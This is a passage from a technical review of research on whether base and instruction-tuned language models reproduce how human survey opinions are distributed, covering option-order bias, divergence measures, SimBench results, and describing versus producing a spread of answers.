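Translating the questions into a country's language was less effective than naming the country at making the model answer like people there. The researchers had the model translate the survey into Russian, Chinese and Turkish. Its answers to the Russian questions still resembled those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans more than those of Russians. For example, 57% of Turkish respondents said that the government should be able to prevent calls for violent protest. The model gave this answer when asked in English how someone from Turkey would respond, but when it was asked in Turkish,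 its answer favored free speech. Poor translation probably isn't the reason, since native speakers rated samples of the translated questions between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5.

One of the study's examples of concentrated answers is a question that asks people to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. Forty-one percent of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose a strong economy, but the model gave that answer a probability of 1.35%, far below the share in any country.

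These examples show that one assistant sometimes gave far too little weight to common answers. They don't show that post-training was the cause, because the study includes no base model and doesn't count how often such cases occur. Durmus and colleagues cite earlier work in which RLHF models spread their probability less evenly than base models did. The prompt also had the assistant complete a sentence about which option it would select, not estimate how people's answers would be divided. The caution about one-sided answers to sentence pairs and hate speech posts therefore applies here too.

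### Answers that depend on the letter "A"

Both studies had treated the probability a model gave each answer letter as the model's view of that answer. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested this assumption in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the U.S. Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey, on topics such as sex, health insurance and employment. The human distribution is very precise because it comes from about 3.2 million people.

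Some survey questions divide people much more evenly than others. The population splits almost equally by sex, for instance, while nearly everyone answers "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. If a model reproduced these distributions, the entropy of its answers would be high on the first question and low on the second. The base models showed almost no such difference, and entropy depended mainly on model size, with larger models spreading their probability more evenly whatever the question.

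The reason was that the models were responding to the letters. Suppose a model always gives 80% to "A". If the options are "A. Male, B. Female", it seems to describe a population that is 80% male. With the options reversed, it describes one that is 80% female. To measure this tendency, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged the probability of the letter "A" over many orders of the options and subtracted the share it would get if the letter made no difference:

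$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{"A"}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of options. The invented model has an A-bias of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Every real model had a substantial bias, which instruction tuning didn't remove. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer.

The researchers suspected that models favor "A" because so many English sentences start with it. When they replaced the label "B" with "I", another common first word, small models preferred "I". Using less common first letters, such as "R" and "S", somewhat reduced the preference for particular labels, but the models then relied more on an option's position in the list.

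A standard correction in survey research is to average the answers over different orders of the options. For the invented model, averaging 80/20 and 20/80 gives 50/50. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used every possible order for questions with up to six options, and a large sample of orders for questions with more. They tested OpenAI's models on at most 50 orders per question because of the cost.

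After this correction, the base models' answers were split almost evenly among the options on every question, regardless of model size. The tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were usually still more even than people's. All 43 models were closer to an even split than to the American population or that of any state. GPT-4 came closest to people, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

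Tuning showed no consistent sign of moving models towards the census. Models with more than 70 billion parameters did clearly improve after tuning, so the result for smaller models shouldn't be extended to all sizes.

### How far the correction changes the earlier results

The census comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure that makes an even split look closer than it might by other standards:

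$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, r) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

Here $p$ is the model's distribution and $r$ is the one it is compared with. The divergence grows very large when the model gives noticeable probability to an answer almost nobody chose. Suppose people divide 98/2 and a model's distribution is 80/20. By this divergence, the model is closer to an even split (0.19) than to the people (0.30). By total variation distance, it is closer to the people (0.18) than to the even split (0.30).

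This can't be the whole explanation, though. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the test on the questions from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, using the measures from the original papers. Every model's answers were again closer to an even split than to the answers of any group or country. They left out OpenAI's models because of the cost, so they didn't retest text-davinci-003 on the survey where its answers had been concentrated.

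Their analysis also suggests a simpler reason why base models seemed to represent some groups better than others. A model that always splits its answers evenly will appear closest to the group whose answers are most evenly divided. On the Pew surveys, the most evenly divided groups were people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, the same groups that Santurkar and colleagues had found closest to base models. People over 65 and widowed people, who had looked poorly represented, gave some of the least evenly divided answers.

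Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift towards liberals after tuning could be an artifact of the same biases. The shuffled scores in the table above are evidence against this for text-davinci-003, because a preference for "A" can't favour liberal answers if the answer labelled "A" is random. Evenly spread answers don't explain the shift either, because davinci's answers were much less concentrated, yet it scores lower for liberals than for conservatives. The tuned model was therefore probably responding to the content of the answers, at least on some questions.

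Santurkar and colleagues and Durmus and colleagues had both shuffled the answer options and concluded that their results held up. That doesn't contradict the later study, because Santurkar and colleagues used only one random order per question. A single shuffle changes which answer benefits from a bias towards "A" but leaves the bias in place. Averaging over many orders of the same question removes it.

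### Spread without knowledge

A base model that gives 50/50 on a survey question may reflect an even division among people, or it may give the options equal probability whatever they say. Its answer to that question alone can't show which is true. Testing it on a question where people divide 95/5 helps, because a model that ignores what the options say will still give 50/50.

Average representativeness scores can hide whether a model knows anything about public opinion. Suppose people divide 40/35/15/10 over four ordered answers. A model that splits its answers evenly has a Wasserstein distance of 0.55 steps, which gives a representativeness score of 0.82. A model that always gives the most popular answer has a distance of 0.95 steps and a score of 0.68. These hypothetical scores are close to the real scores of the base models and text-davinci-003, respectively, so a drop of that size could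 occur after tuning even if the base model had known nothing about public opinion.

Two details in Santurkar and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The best score in the table belongs to ada, the smallest base model in the study, with 350 million parameters against davinci's 175 billion. The base models also gave "Refused" 13% to 21% of the probability, while text-davinci-003 gave it 2% and only about 1.5% of people refused to answer. This didn't lower the base models' representativeness scores, which leave that option out.

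An even average doesn't prove that a model has no information, either. A model that always answers "A" has a perfectly even average when the order of the options is shuffled, although it was never undecided in any single run. It may have failed to understand the format of lettered options, a skill that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest small models lack. Base models aren't always indifferent between the options, since those that Madaan and colleagues later tested on ChaosNLI were closer to the human distribution than an even split was.

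The same averaging helps explain why one study found tuned answers too concentrated and the other found them too even. Suppose a question has three options, which can be listed in six orders, and a tuned model always puts 99% on one option. It chooses "agree" in four of the orders and each of the other two options in one. Its average is about 66/17/17, which looks like moderate disagreement. That average measures how the model responds to the content of the options, but a user who asks the question once still gets a nearly certain answer.

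Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also checked whether models could produce realistic individuals. They had models fill in whole census forms, with each answer added to the prompt for the next question, and trained a classifier to separate these forms from real ones. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time for every model. In an earlier study by Argyle and colleagues, GPT-3 predicted some survey answers fairly well, but the prompts included the same person's real answers to all the other questions, which made the task much easier than generating a population from nothing.

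This work established that a high similarity score on a multiple-choice survey is not enough to show that a base model represents how people's opinions divide. A comparison must correct for option order and include an even split across the answers as a baseline. This weakens the original argument that tuning destroyed an accurate picture of public opinion, since the base models may never have had one.

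Earlier work left open whether tuning makes a model's answers more concentrated than people's, and whether it removes any real information the model had about how people disagree. Answering these questions requires comparing base models with their tuned versions, using survey questions on which the base model has been shown to match people's answers better than an even split would. Some tests from 2026 avoid the problem of option order, and other researchers have trained models directly on survey answers to see whether they can learn to produce a realistic spread.

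## Thirteen pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on 20 datasets

In *SIMBENCH*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on questions ranging from opinion surveys to gambles and moral dilemmas. They found that tuning improves a model's predictions when people mostly agree and worsens them when people are divided.

### Twenty datasets in one format

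Their benchmark, SimBench, includes ChaosNLI, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, three collections from earlier experiments. The other 17 datasets include personality tests, quiz questions, ratings of jokes, beliefs about conspiracy theories, and large surveys from Africa, Europe and Latin America. One item asks whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit the people on a crossing or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers. Hu and colleagues turned every item into an English multiple-choice question and calculated the share of people who chose each option.

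SimBench tests models on two sets of items. SimBenchPop has 7,167 items, with at most 500 from any dataset, and compares models with everyone who answered. SimBenchGrouped has 6,343 items from five large surveys and compares models with one group at a time, such as people aged 30 to 49.

The number of people who responded to each item varies widely. About 69,000 people answered the average question on trust in science, but only 17 chose between the average pair of gambles, and about 10 judged each item in a number-guessing task. Ten people drawn at random from an evenly divided population will differ from the 50/50 split by a TVD of 0.12 on average. Wu and Bodhwani advise researchers to account for this uncertainty when comparing models, especially when the differences between models are smaller than the sampling error.

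### What scores of 0 and 100 mean

The SimBench score for item $i$ is

$$S_i = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P_i, Q_i)}{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{j \in D}\mathrm{TVD}(P_j, U_j)}\right)$$

Here $P_i$ is the human distribution, $Q_i$ is the model's, $U_j$ is an even split over the options of item $j$, and $D$ is the item's dataset. The score divides the model's error by the average error of an even split in the same dataset. A model with no error scores 100. One that always predicts an even split averages 0, and a model that does worse gets a negative score.

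A score of 100 is unattainable in practice, because even a second sample of people would not match the first exactly. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) uses a different scale, on which 100 means about as close as another human sample of the same size would be, so scores on the two scales aren't comparable.

The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, followed by GPT-4.1 with 34.55 and DeepSeek-R1 with 34.52. Hu and colleagues write that Claude's predictions are still closer to an even split than to people's answers, but the score doesn't imply this, because it measures the size of the error and not whether the predictions were too even or too one-sided. Suppose people divide 80/20 in a dataset where an even split is off by 0.30 on average. A model that predicts 98/2 is off by 0.18 and scores 40, but it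 is 0.48 away from an even split, so its prediction is closer to people's answers.

The best base model, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 from Ai2, scored 15.90. Ten models scored below 0, and seven of those were tuned. All 45 date from 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The paper's full list of scores contains 13 base models with a finished assistant built on each:

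| Model | Parameters | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 8.84 | −12.04 | −20.88 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.75 | 6.36 | −2.39 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 11.92 | 20.75 | +8.83 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 12.27 | 23.76 | +11.49 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 13.34 | 27.61 | +14.27 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 4.12 | −0.15 | −4.27 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 1.21 | 16.56 | +15.35 |
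| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | −0.65 | −1.91 | −1.26 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 7.66 | 18.62 | +10.96 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 5.53 | 18.33 | +12.80 |
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 2.56 | −21.36 | −23.92 |
| OLMo 2 | 13 billion | 13.83 | 9.59 | −4.24 |
| OLMo 2 | 32 billion | 15.90 | 18.32 | +2.42 |

All five models below 10 billion parameters got worse after tuning, and seven of the eight larger ones got better. The average change was only about +1.5 points. So tuning does not generally make these models worse at representing human opinion, at least when researchers ask the tuned models for percentages, as Hu and colleagues did.

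### Gains on consensus, losses on divided questions

The effect of tuning varied with how much people disagreed on a question, which the averages don't show. Hu and colleagues grouped the questions by the normalized entropy of the human answers and calculated the average gain from tuning in each group. Where nearly everyone agreed, the gain was as much as 40 points. It shrank as disagreement increased, disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss above that.

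An entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76/24 on a yes/no question, and the 60/30/10 example from the start of this reference has an entropy of 0.82. This level of disagreement is not extreme, and many ordinary survey questions are near or above the point where tuning stops helping.

The correlation between human entropy and the gain from tuning was −0.942, but it was calculated from group averages, which smooth out the differences between individual questions. In a separate regression on single questions, human entropy, the dataset and the model together explained only 17% of the variation in a model's error. The trend is therefore clear on average but of little use for predicting how tuning will affect any one question.

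In that regression, the base models' TVD from people fell by 0.245 between an entropy of 0 and 1, while the tuned models' TVD rose by 0.100. Because the regression gives every dataset its own baseline, the trend can't come entirely from, for example, quiz questions on which people agree and tuned models know the answer.

### How much of the slope a flat guess could explain

Base models may look good on divided questions because they spread their probability out whatever the question, much as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found on surveys. Hu and colleagues' score makes this easy to miss, because a guess that splits probability evenly scores 0 on average across a dataset, but not on each question. Suppose, for example, that the human answers in a dataset are 0.25 away from an even split on average. On a question where people divide 55/45, the distance is 0.05, and the even guess scores 80.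 On a yes/no question with a unanimous answer, the distance is 0.5, and the same guess scores −100. The guess contains no information about either question, but it scores 180 points higher on the divided one.

If base models behaved exactly like this, a tuned model with the same error on every question would produce the whole pattern. It would beat the flat guess on consensus questions and lose to it on divided ones. The 13 tuned models' average TVD on SimBenchPop is 0.297. A flat guess has that error when people divide about 80/20, at an entropy of roughly 0.73, which is not far below the 0.8 that Hu and colleagues observed. (This is a rough calculation, which treats every question as having two options.)

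The regression gives a better estimate of how much flat predictions can't explain. The gap between base and tuned models changes by 0.345 across the full range of entropy, and base models improving accounts for 0.245 of that, or about 70%. Flat predictions could explain all of this part, since the error of a flat guess on yes/no questions falls by even more, from 0.5 to 0. The other 30% comes from tuned models getting worse as people disagree more, which flatness in base models can't cause. The split is approximate because the regression includes tuned models that have no base partner, such as GPT-4.1, and because sampling error also grows as people disagree more.

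Base models carry some information about people's answers. On SimBenchPop, the 13 in the table have an average TVD of 0.301, compared with 0.335 for an even split. The paper doesn't report the even split's score within each group of questions, so readers can't tell whether base models beat it on the questions that divide people, where they are supposed to be strong.

### Token probabilities against stated percentages

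The comparison also changes the prompt and the way answers are measured, along with the type of model. Hu and colleagues told both kinds of model that they were a group of people with certain characteristics. They then asked the tuned models to state what percentage of the group they estimated would choose each option. The base models only had to continue the text with one option's letter, and Hu and colleagues read their token probabilities.

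Hu and colleagues had good reasons to read the two kinds of model differently. Base models don't reliably follow a request for percentages, and every tuned model they tested scored much lower when they read it through token probabilities instead, with many falling far below 0. Tuning would therefore have looked more harmful on average if they had read both kinds through token probabilities. These results don't separate consensus questions from divided ones, so we can't tell from them how the slope would change. It probably would have been steeper, because concentrated token probabilities lower scores most where people disagree.

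*Speak vs. Know* (2026) shows how much the reading method matters. It measured the normalized entropy of six models' answers to opinion questions under assigned personas. The average was 0.32 for token probabilities and 0.85 for stated percentages, compared with 0.75 for people. Changing only the method therefore moved the entropy by 0.53, whereas the difference that Hu and colleagues attribute to tuning in SimBench is 0.11.

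*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) removes this problem by giving base and tuned models the same prompt and counting single answers from each. With Qwen2.5, the researchers added the weight changes from tuning to the base model in steps. The average TVD from five target distributions rose at every step, from 0.198 to 0.519. Only the weights changed, so the loss of spread in the model's own answers must come from tuning, though five targets are far fewer than 7,167 questions.

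### What the mediation analysis assumes

Hu and colleagues tried to separate the benefits of tuning from its harms with a mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate quantity and the part that doesn't. The intermediate quantity was the entropy of the model's predictions. They fitted two regressions, both controlling for human entropy, the dataset and the model family.

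1. Tuning lowered the entropy of a model's predictions by 0.11.
2. With tuning held constant, one extra unit of entropy went with 15.60 more points.

Multiplying these gives an indirect effect of −1.74 points through reduced entropy (the rounded figures give −1.72). Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining direct effect of +6.46 points to better instruction following. The total effect is +4.72 points.

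Their causal claim does not hold because the reading method, which also affects the scores, changed along with tuning. The +6.46 therefore includes whatever models gain from being asked for percentages, and the 0.11 mixes the effects of tuning and the reading method on entropy. The regressions also don't control for model size, though they do control for model family.

The second regression also assumes that extra entropy has the same effect on every question. This contradicts the paper's main finding. A flatter prediction helps when people divide 55/45 and hurts when they divide 95/5. The 15.60 is an average over the questions in the benchmark, and a benchmark with more consensus questions could give a smaller or negative number. Two opposing effects are plausible, but their estimated sizes shouldn't be taken as measurements of what tuning does.

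The total of +4.72 is also well above the average of +1.5 across the 13 pairs. The two figures needn't match, because the +1.5 covers both sets of items, and the paper doesn't list the models in the mediation analysis.

### Mass-covering and mode-seeking training

Hu and colleagues explain the trade-off through two kinds of training objective. Both can be written with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure from the census comparison, whose value depends on which distribution comes first. In the forward direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, the target $p$ comes before the model $q$, so each term of the sum is weighted by the target's probability. If the target often gives an answer that the model almost never gives, the term for that answer becomes very large. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how this forces a model in pre-training to keep some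 probability on everything that occurs in its data, which is why people call the objective mass-covering.

The reverse direction, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, weights each term by the model's own probability. An answer with almost no weight in $q$ adds almost nothing to the sum, so a model incurs little penalty for dropping an answer that many people give. The penalty is large when the model gives answers that are rare in the target. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a model can therefore concentrate on one peak (or mode) of the target and miss the others, which is why the objective is called mode-seeking.

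Suppose that on a five-point scale, 48% of people strongly disagree, 48% strongly agree, and almost nobody is in between.

| Distribution over the five points | Forward KL (mass-covering) | Reverse KL (mode-seeking) |
|---|---|---|
| People: 48/1/2/1/48 | – | – |
| Even spread: 20/20/20/20/20 | 0.73 | 1.31 |
| One peak: 96/1/1/1/1 | 1.54 | 0.62 |
| Exact copy: 48/1/2/1/48 | 0 | 0 |

If a model could learn only the even spread or the single peak, training on forward KL would produce the even spread, which covers both camps but also adds a large middle group that doesn't exist. Training on reverse KL would produce the single peak, which leaves out half the population.

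The last row is difficult to explain this way. An exact copy is the best answer under both objectives, so they favour different answers only when the model can't produce one, and a language model can easily put 48% on each of two options. The target in training with rewards is also the model's starting distribution reweighted towards highly rated answers, not the distribution of human opinion, and it may already be one-sided. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), which develops the theory that Hu and colleagues cite, shows that maximizing reward alone puts all probability on the single best text, even when the model has explored every alternative. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to the reward objective and treats the KL term as limiting it. On this account, the direction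 of the KL divergence matters less than what the training rewards.

The SimBench scores don't settle the matter, though one set of them fits the simple version badly. Ai2 released its OLMo 2 models after each stage of post-training:

| OLMo 2 | Base | After instruction tuning | After DPO | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.56 | −11.36 | −19.62 | −21.36 |
| 13 billion | 13.83 | −20.54 | 9.42 | 9.59 |
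| 32 billion | 15.90 | 11.28 | 19.80 | 18.32 |

Instruction tuning in the narrow sense uses the mass-covering objective. All three models lost points at that stage, and two of them then gained points from preference training. But the measurement also changes from token probabilities to stated percentages between the first two columns, and the scores cover all questions, not just the divided ones.

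Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) give a different explanation in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. They compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on more than 10,000 decisions that people made in games. In bargaining, negotiation and other games with several rounds, base models beat tuned models at predicting people's choices by nearly ten comparisons to one. Tuned models did better in one-shot textbook games, choices between lotteries and the first round of the longer games. The researchers conclude that tuning pushes models towards what a player ought to do, which is a good guess at what people will do until they start to reciprocate and retaliate. On some of SimBench's consensus questions, most people may do what a norm recommends, in which case both explanations would predict the same gains from tuning.

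### Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments

If post-training narrows a model because of what it rewards, training on records of human behaviour should narrow it less. Hu and colleagues tested this with Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) presented as a foundation model of human cognition. Centaur is a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model further trained on Psych-101, a large collection of people's choices in laboratory experiments. Minitaur is the 8-billion-parameter version.

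| Llama 3.1 | Base | Assistant | Trained on experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.12 | −0.15 | 14.50 |
| 70 billion | 1.21 | 16.56 | 8.54 |

Both kinds of training improved the 70-billion-parameter model. The assistant did best on questions where people agreed. As disagreement increased, it lost its advantage, while Centaur improved from a low starting point. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that training on behaviour preserves the base model's ability to represent disagreement, and suggest combining the two methods.

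The flat-guess objection applies here too, because Hu and colleagues took Centaur's predictions from its token probabilities, and a model that always guessed an even split would also score higher where people disagree more. Centaur's average of 8.54 does mean that it learned a little more than to guess evenly. The smaller Minitaur scored higher than Centaur, although larger models generally did better, and Hu and colleagues don't explain why.

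Centaur's ranking also depends heavily on how researchers question it. *BehaviorBench* (2026) ranked models on nine tasks that compare their answers with human distributions. Centaur came second when the researchers prompted it repeatedly and counted its answers, and last when they asked it to state the distribution. Centaur was trained to make choices as participants do, not to estimate what share of participants made each choice.

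Critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it predicts behaviour without proposing a mechanism for it. This objection matters for psychology, but less for whether a model's answers vary the way people's do.

A newer model in the same line, Chiron, did better against strong competition. According to *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), its average error on the distribution of answers in 15 held-out studies was 0.076 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.125 to 0.164 for the other models. The three frontier models in that comparison exaggerated the effects of experiments more than the unadapted Qwen model on which Chiron is based, and in one experiment their answers did not vary within a condition.

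### Which groups models simulate worst

For the five large surveys, Hu and colleagues also compared how well a model predicted a group's answers and the whole population's answers to the same question. All five models in this comparison did worse on groups, by 1.27 points (DeepSeek-V3) to 4.61 points (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning).

The average loss was largest, at 9.91 points, for groups defined by how religious people are or how often they practise. It was 4.97 points for political affiliation or ideology, 4.83 for religious affiliation, 4.51 for income or social standing, 2.55 for education, 1.50 for age and 1.24 for gender. Hu and colleagues regard these figures as an upper bound because they picked questions on which groups differ most.

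The ranking may reflect how far each group's answers are from the national average, so it doesn't necessarily mean that models know less about religious people than about women. A model that ignored the group and always repeated its national estimate would lose little accuracy on gender if men and women both answer much like the country as a whole, but a lot on religiosity if devout and secular people answer very differently. Separating the two explanations would require scoring the national distribution as a prediction for each group, which Hu and colleagues don't report. The result agrees with the survey experiment by Wang, Shan and Ku, in which models flattened attitude differences most between religious and ethnic groups.

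Results vary even more by dataset. The five best models did well on opinion surveys, scoring around 60 on OpinionQA, but they often did worse than an even split on Machiavellianism, conspiracy beliefs and the funniness of jokes. Hu and colleagues suspect that safety training stops models from simulating unpopular attitudes. All five models are tuned, so this comparison can't show whether their base versions would have done better.

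### No gain from extra reasoning

Longer reasoning made little difference to the scores. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27.77 at its low reasoning setting and 28.99 at its high one, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 40.80 to 39.46 when allowed 4,000 tokens of reasoning. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4.1 went from 34.55 to 33.11 and DeepSeek-V3 from 32.89 to 33.16. All four models were already tuned and all stated percentages, so these results concern how well an assistant estimates a distribution. They don't show whether reasoning narrows the range of an assistant's own answers.

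Hu and colleagues suggest that deliberation makes a model too rational to predict people who answer by rules of thumb. They didn't test this, and four comparisons with modest amounts of reasoning can't rule out that more reasoning would help. Performance was more closely related to general knowledge than to mathematical ability. Across eight models, the SimBench score correlated at 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but at only 0.48 with results on competition mathematics.

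## Describing a spread of opinion versus producing it

A tuned model can accurately estimate how people divide on a question and still give everyone who asks the same answer. SimBench can't separate describing a spread of opinion from producing one, because Hu and colleagues asked tuned models to state percentages but measured base models by their token probabilities. Other teams have tested both abilities in the same model.

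Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared describing a distribution with producing one in five tuned models, including GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. They first gave the model an imaginary coin's chance of landing on heads and asked for a flip. The model's token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the chances in the prompt, but it came close to them when it wrote a string of 30 flips or stated the chances.

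They then tested the models on surveys, where the prompt doesn't supply the right distribution. They took 100 questions each from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA and ran a new survey in which 346 people read book summaries and rated how likely they were to read each book. The models had to reproduce the answers of a group, such as Democrats or women. Some prompts only named the group, while others also gave the group's real answers to the five most similar questions. The table shows the average TVD over both kinds of prompt.

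| Model | Stated distribution | String of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |
| Even split | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.363 |

All the stated distributions were closer to people's answers than an even split was, and all the token probabilities were further away. (Ni and colleagues later found a similar advantage for stated distributions on hate speech and emotions.) GPT-4's token probabilities improved from 0.550 to 0.273 after temperature scaling, so the small probabilities it gave to less likely answers still contained useful information. Llama 3's improved only to 0.469.

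Meister and colleagues treat the string of 30 answers as a simulation of 30 people. The string's error was larger than the stated distribution's, by 9% for GPT-3.5 and 44% for Claude Opus. Some error is unavoidable, since 30 random answers would miss the target by 0.115 on average. But a string isn't much like a random sample, because each letter can depend on the ones before it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* examined similar lists from GPT-4o and found that the items came in nearly the same order each time. When the list had only one item, GPT-4o went back to a fixed answer. Writing a list is therefore closer to describing a distribution than to producing one, and the token probabilities better indicate what a user would receive.

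Meister and colleagues also asked crowd workers to estimate the answers to the American surveys. The workers' average error was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated distributions on the same questions. GPT-4's lower error is a modest achievement, because people are known to be poor at guessing what members of the opposing party think, and few researchers would replace a survey with such guesses.

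### Base and tuned models as survey respondents

That comparison included only tuned models, so it can't show whether tuning causes the gap between describing and producing. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three base models alongside their tuned versions. It used 59 four-option questions from a Pew poll on economic inequality and covered seven populations: Americans in general, Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people.

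In one task, the models answered as respondents. A base model continued an interview transcript in which the participant had just said, for example, "I am a Democrat." A tuned model was told to answer as a participant with that attribute. Each model answered every question 100 times in its own words, without seeing the four options, and a judge model matched each answer to one of them. This avoids the preference for the letter "A" that had distorted earlier surveys. In the other task, the models saw the options and estimated what percentage of the population would choose each one.

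The average TVD from people's answers was:

| Model | Stating percentages: base | Stating percentages: tuned | As respondents: base | As respondents: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |
| Even split | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.271 |

When the models answered as respondents, the base models were closer to people than the tuned models were in all 21 combinations of model pair and population. The tuned models gave more repetitive answers. Pairs of their answers shared 8 to 14 times as many two-word sequences as pairs of base-model answers, even though the researchers had raised the tuned models' temperature to 1.5.

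The tuned versions stated percentages more accurately on average than their base models in two of the three pairs. They did better in 14 of the 21 comparisons, counted from the paper's detailed results. All three did worse than their base models on very conservative Americans. Claude Opus 4.6, which has no public base version, had the lowest average error of all the models, 0.142.

Base models have a large advantage as respondents, but they were only slightly better than an even split. They beat it in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance but in only 11 by TVD. Six of those 11 wins were for Democrats and very liberal people, whose answers were the most one-sided and so the least like an even split. The other five wins were by 0.023 or less. For Republicans and very conservative people, an even split was closer by TVD than every base model.

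The two measures differ so much because Wasserstein distance penalises near misses less than distant ones, while TVD penalises them equally. Suppose people divide 10/60/20/10 over four ordered answers and a model divides 10/25/55/10. The model and an even split both have a TVD of 0.35 from people. The model's Wasserstein distance is also 0.35, because its misplaced share is only one step away, but the even split's is 0.50, because it puts too much on both ends. A model could gain some of this advantage just by favouring moderate answers on every question, so the 20 wins are weaker evidence of knowledge than they seem.

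Sampling error, by contrast, makes the TVD comparison slightly unfair to the base models. The judge model could classify only about 80% of their answers, which leaves about 80 per question. Eighty random draws from an evenly divided population would be off by about 0.08 on average, whereas an even split has no sampling error.

The judge model is another weak point. It agreed with a member of the research team on 74% of 200 answers, counting answers that either of them considered unusable. Its mistakes may have hurt the tuned models more than the base models. If a model gives nearly the same reply 100 times and the judge misclassifies one, it will probably misclassify the others the same way, which moves the whole distribution to the wrong option. Mistakes about more varied replies can partly cancel out. The result doesn't depend entirely on the judge, though. When Grief-Albert and colleagues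 used token probabilities instead, the base versions of Qwen3 were again closer to people than the tuned ones at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

### Distances between groups

Earlier studies had disagreed about whether models shrink or exaggerate the differences between groups. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that base models shrank them and tuned models exaggerated them. For each of the 15 pairs among their six groups, they measured the TVD between the two groups' real answers and compared it with the TVD between the model's answers for those groups. The base models' distances averaged 66% to 70% of the human ones, and the tuned models' averaged 201% to 224%.

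The base models were also better at ranking the 15 pairs of groups from most similar to most different. Their rank correlations with the human distances were between 0.61 and 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the tuned models, but the base and tuned versions of the largest model were almost equal (0.61 and 0.59). The pairs also aren't independent, because they reuse the same six groups, so they are weaker evidence on ranking than 15 independent pairs would be.

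The 70% figure probably overstates how much of the difference between groups the base models reproduce. Two random samples of 80 answers from the same evenly divided population will differ by a TVD of about 0.11 by chance. Some of the distance between a base model's groups is this kind of noise, so the base models may shrink group differences by more than 30%.

Grief-Albert and colleagues take the doubling in tuned models as a sign of stereotyped personas. The doubling could also result from the loss of spread within each group, which can inflate small differences between groups, as in the earlier persona studies.

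The book survey by Meister and colleagues gives more direct evidence of stereotyping. When models answered as Democrats, they chose "very likely to read" 25% of the time on average and "very unlikely" 13% of the time. Real Democrats chose "very likely" 12% of the time and "very unlikely" 33% of the time. A loss of spread alone can't explain this, because the models were wrong about which answers are popular. Showing them the group's real answers to similar questions greatly reduced the error.

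### Following a stated 70/30 split

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* uses invented targets and states them in the prompt, which rules out the explanation that a model does badly as a survey respondent because it doesn't know what people think. When the prompt told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 attempts. With the percentages swapped, it always answered B. When the target was split evenly between 1 and 5, with nothing in between, it avoided the middle numbers but answered 1 every time.

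A higher temperature couldn't have fixed this. GPT-4o's raw score for A was 14.75 points above its score for B. If $g$ is the gap and $T$ the temperature, then

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = e^{g/T}, \qquad T = \frac{g}{\ln(p_A/p_B)} = \frac{14.75}{\ln(0.7/0.3)} \approx 17.4$$

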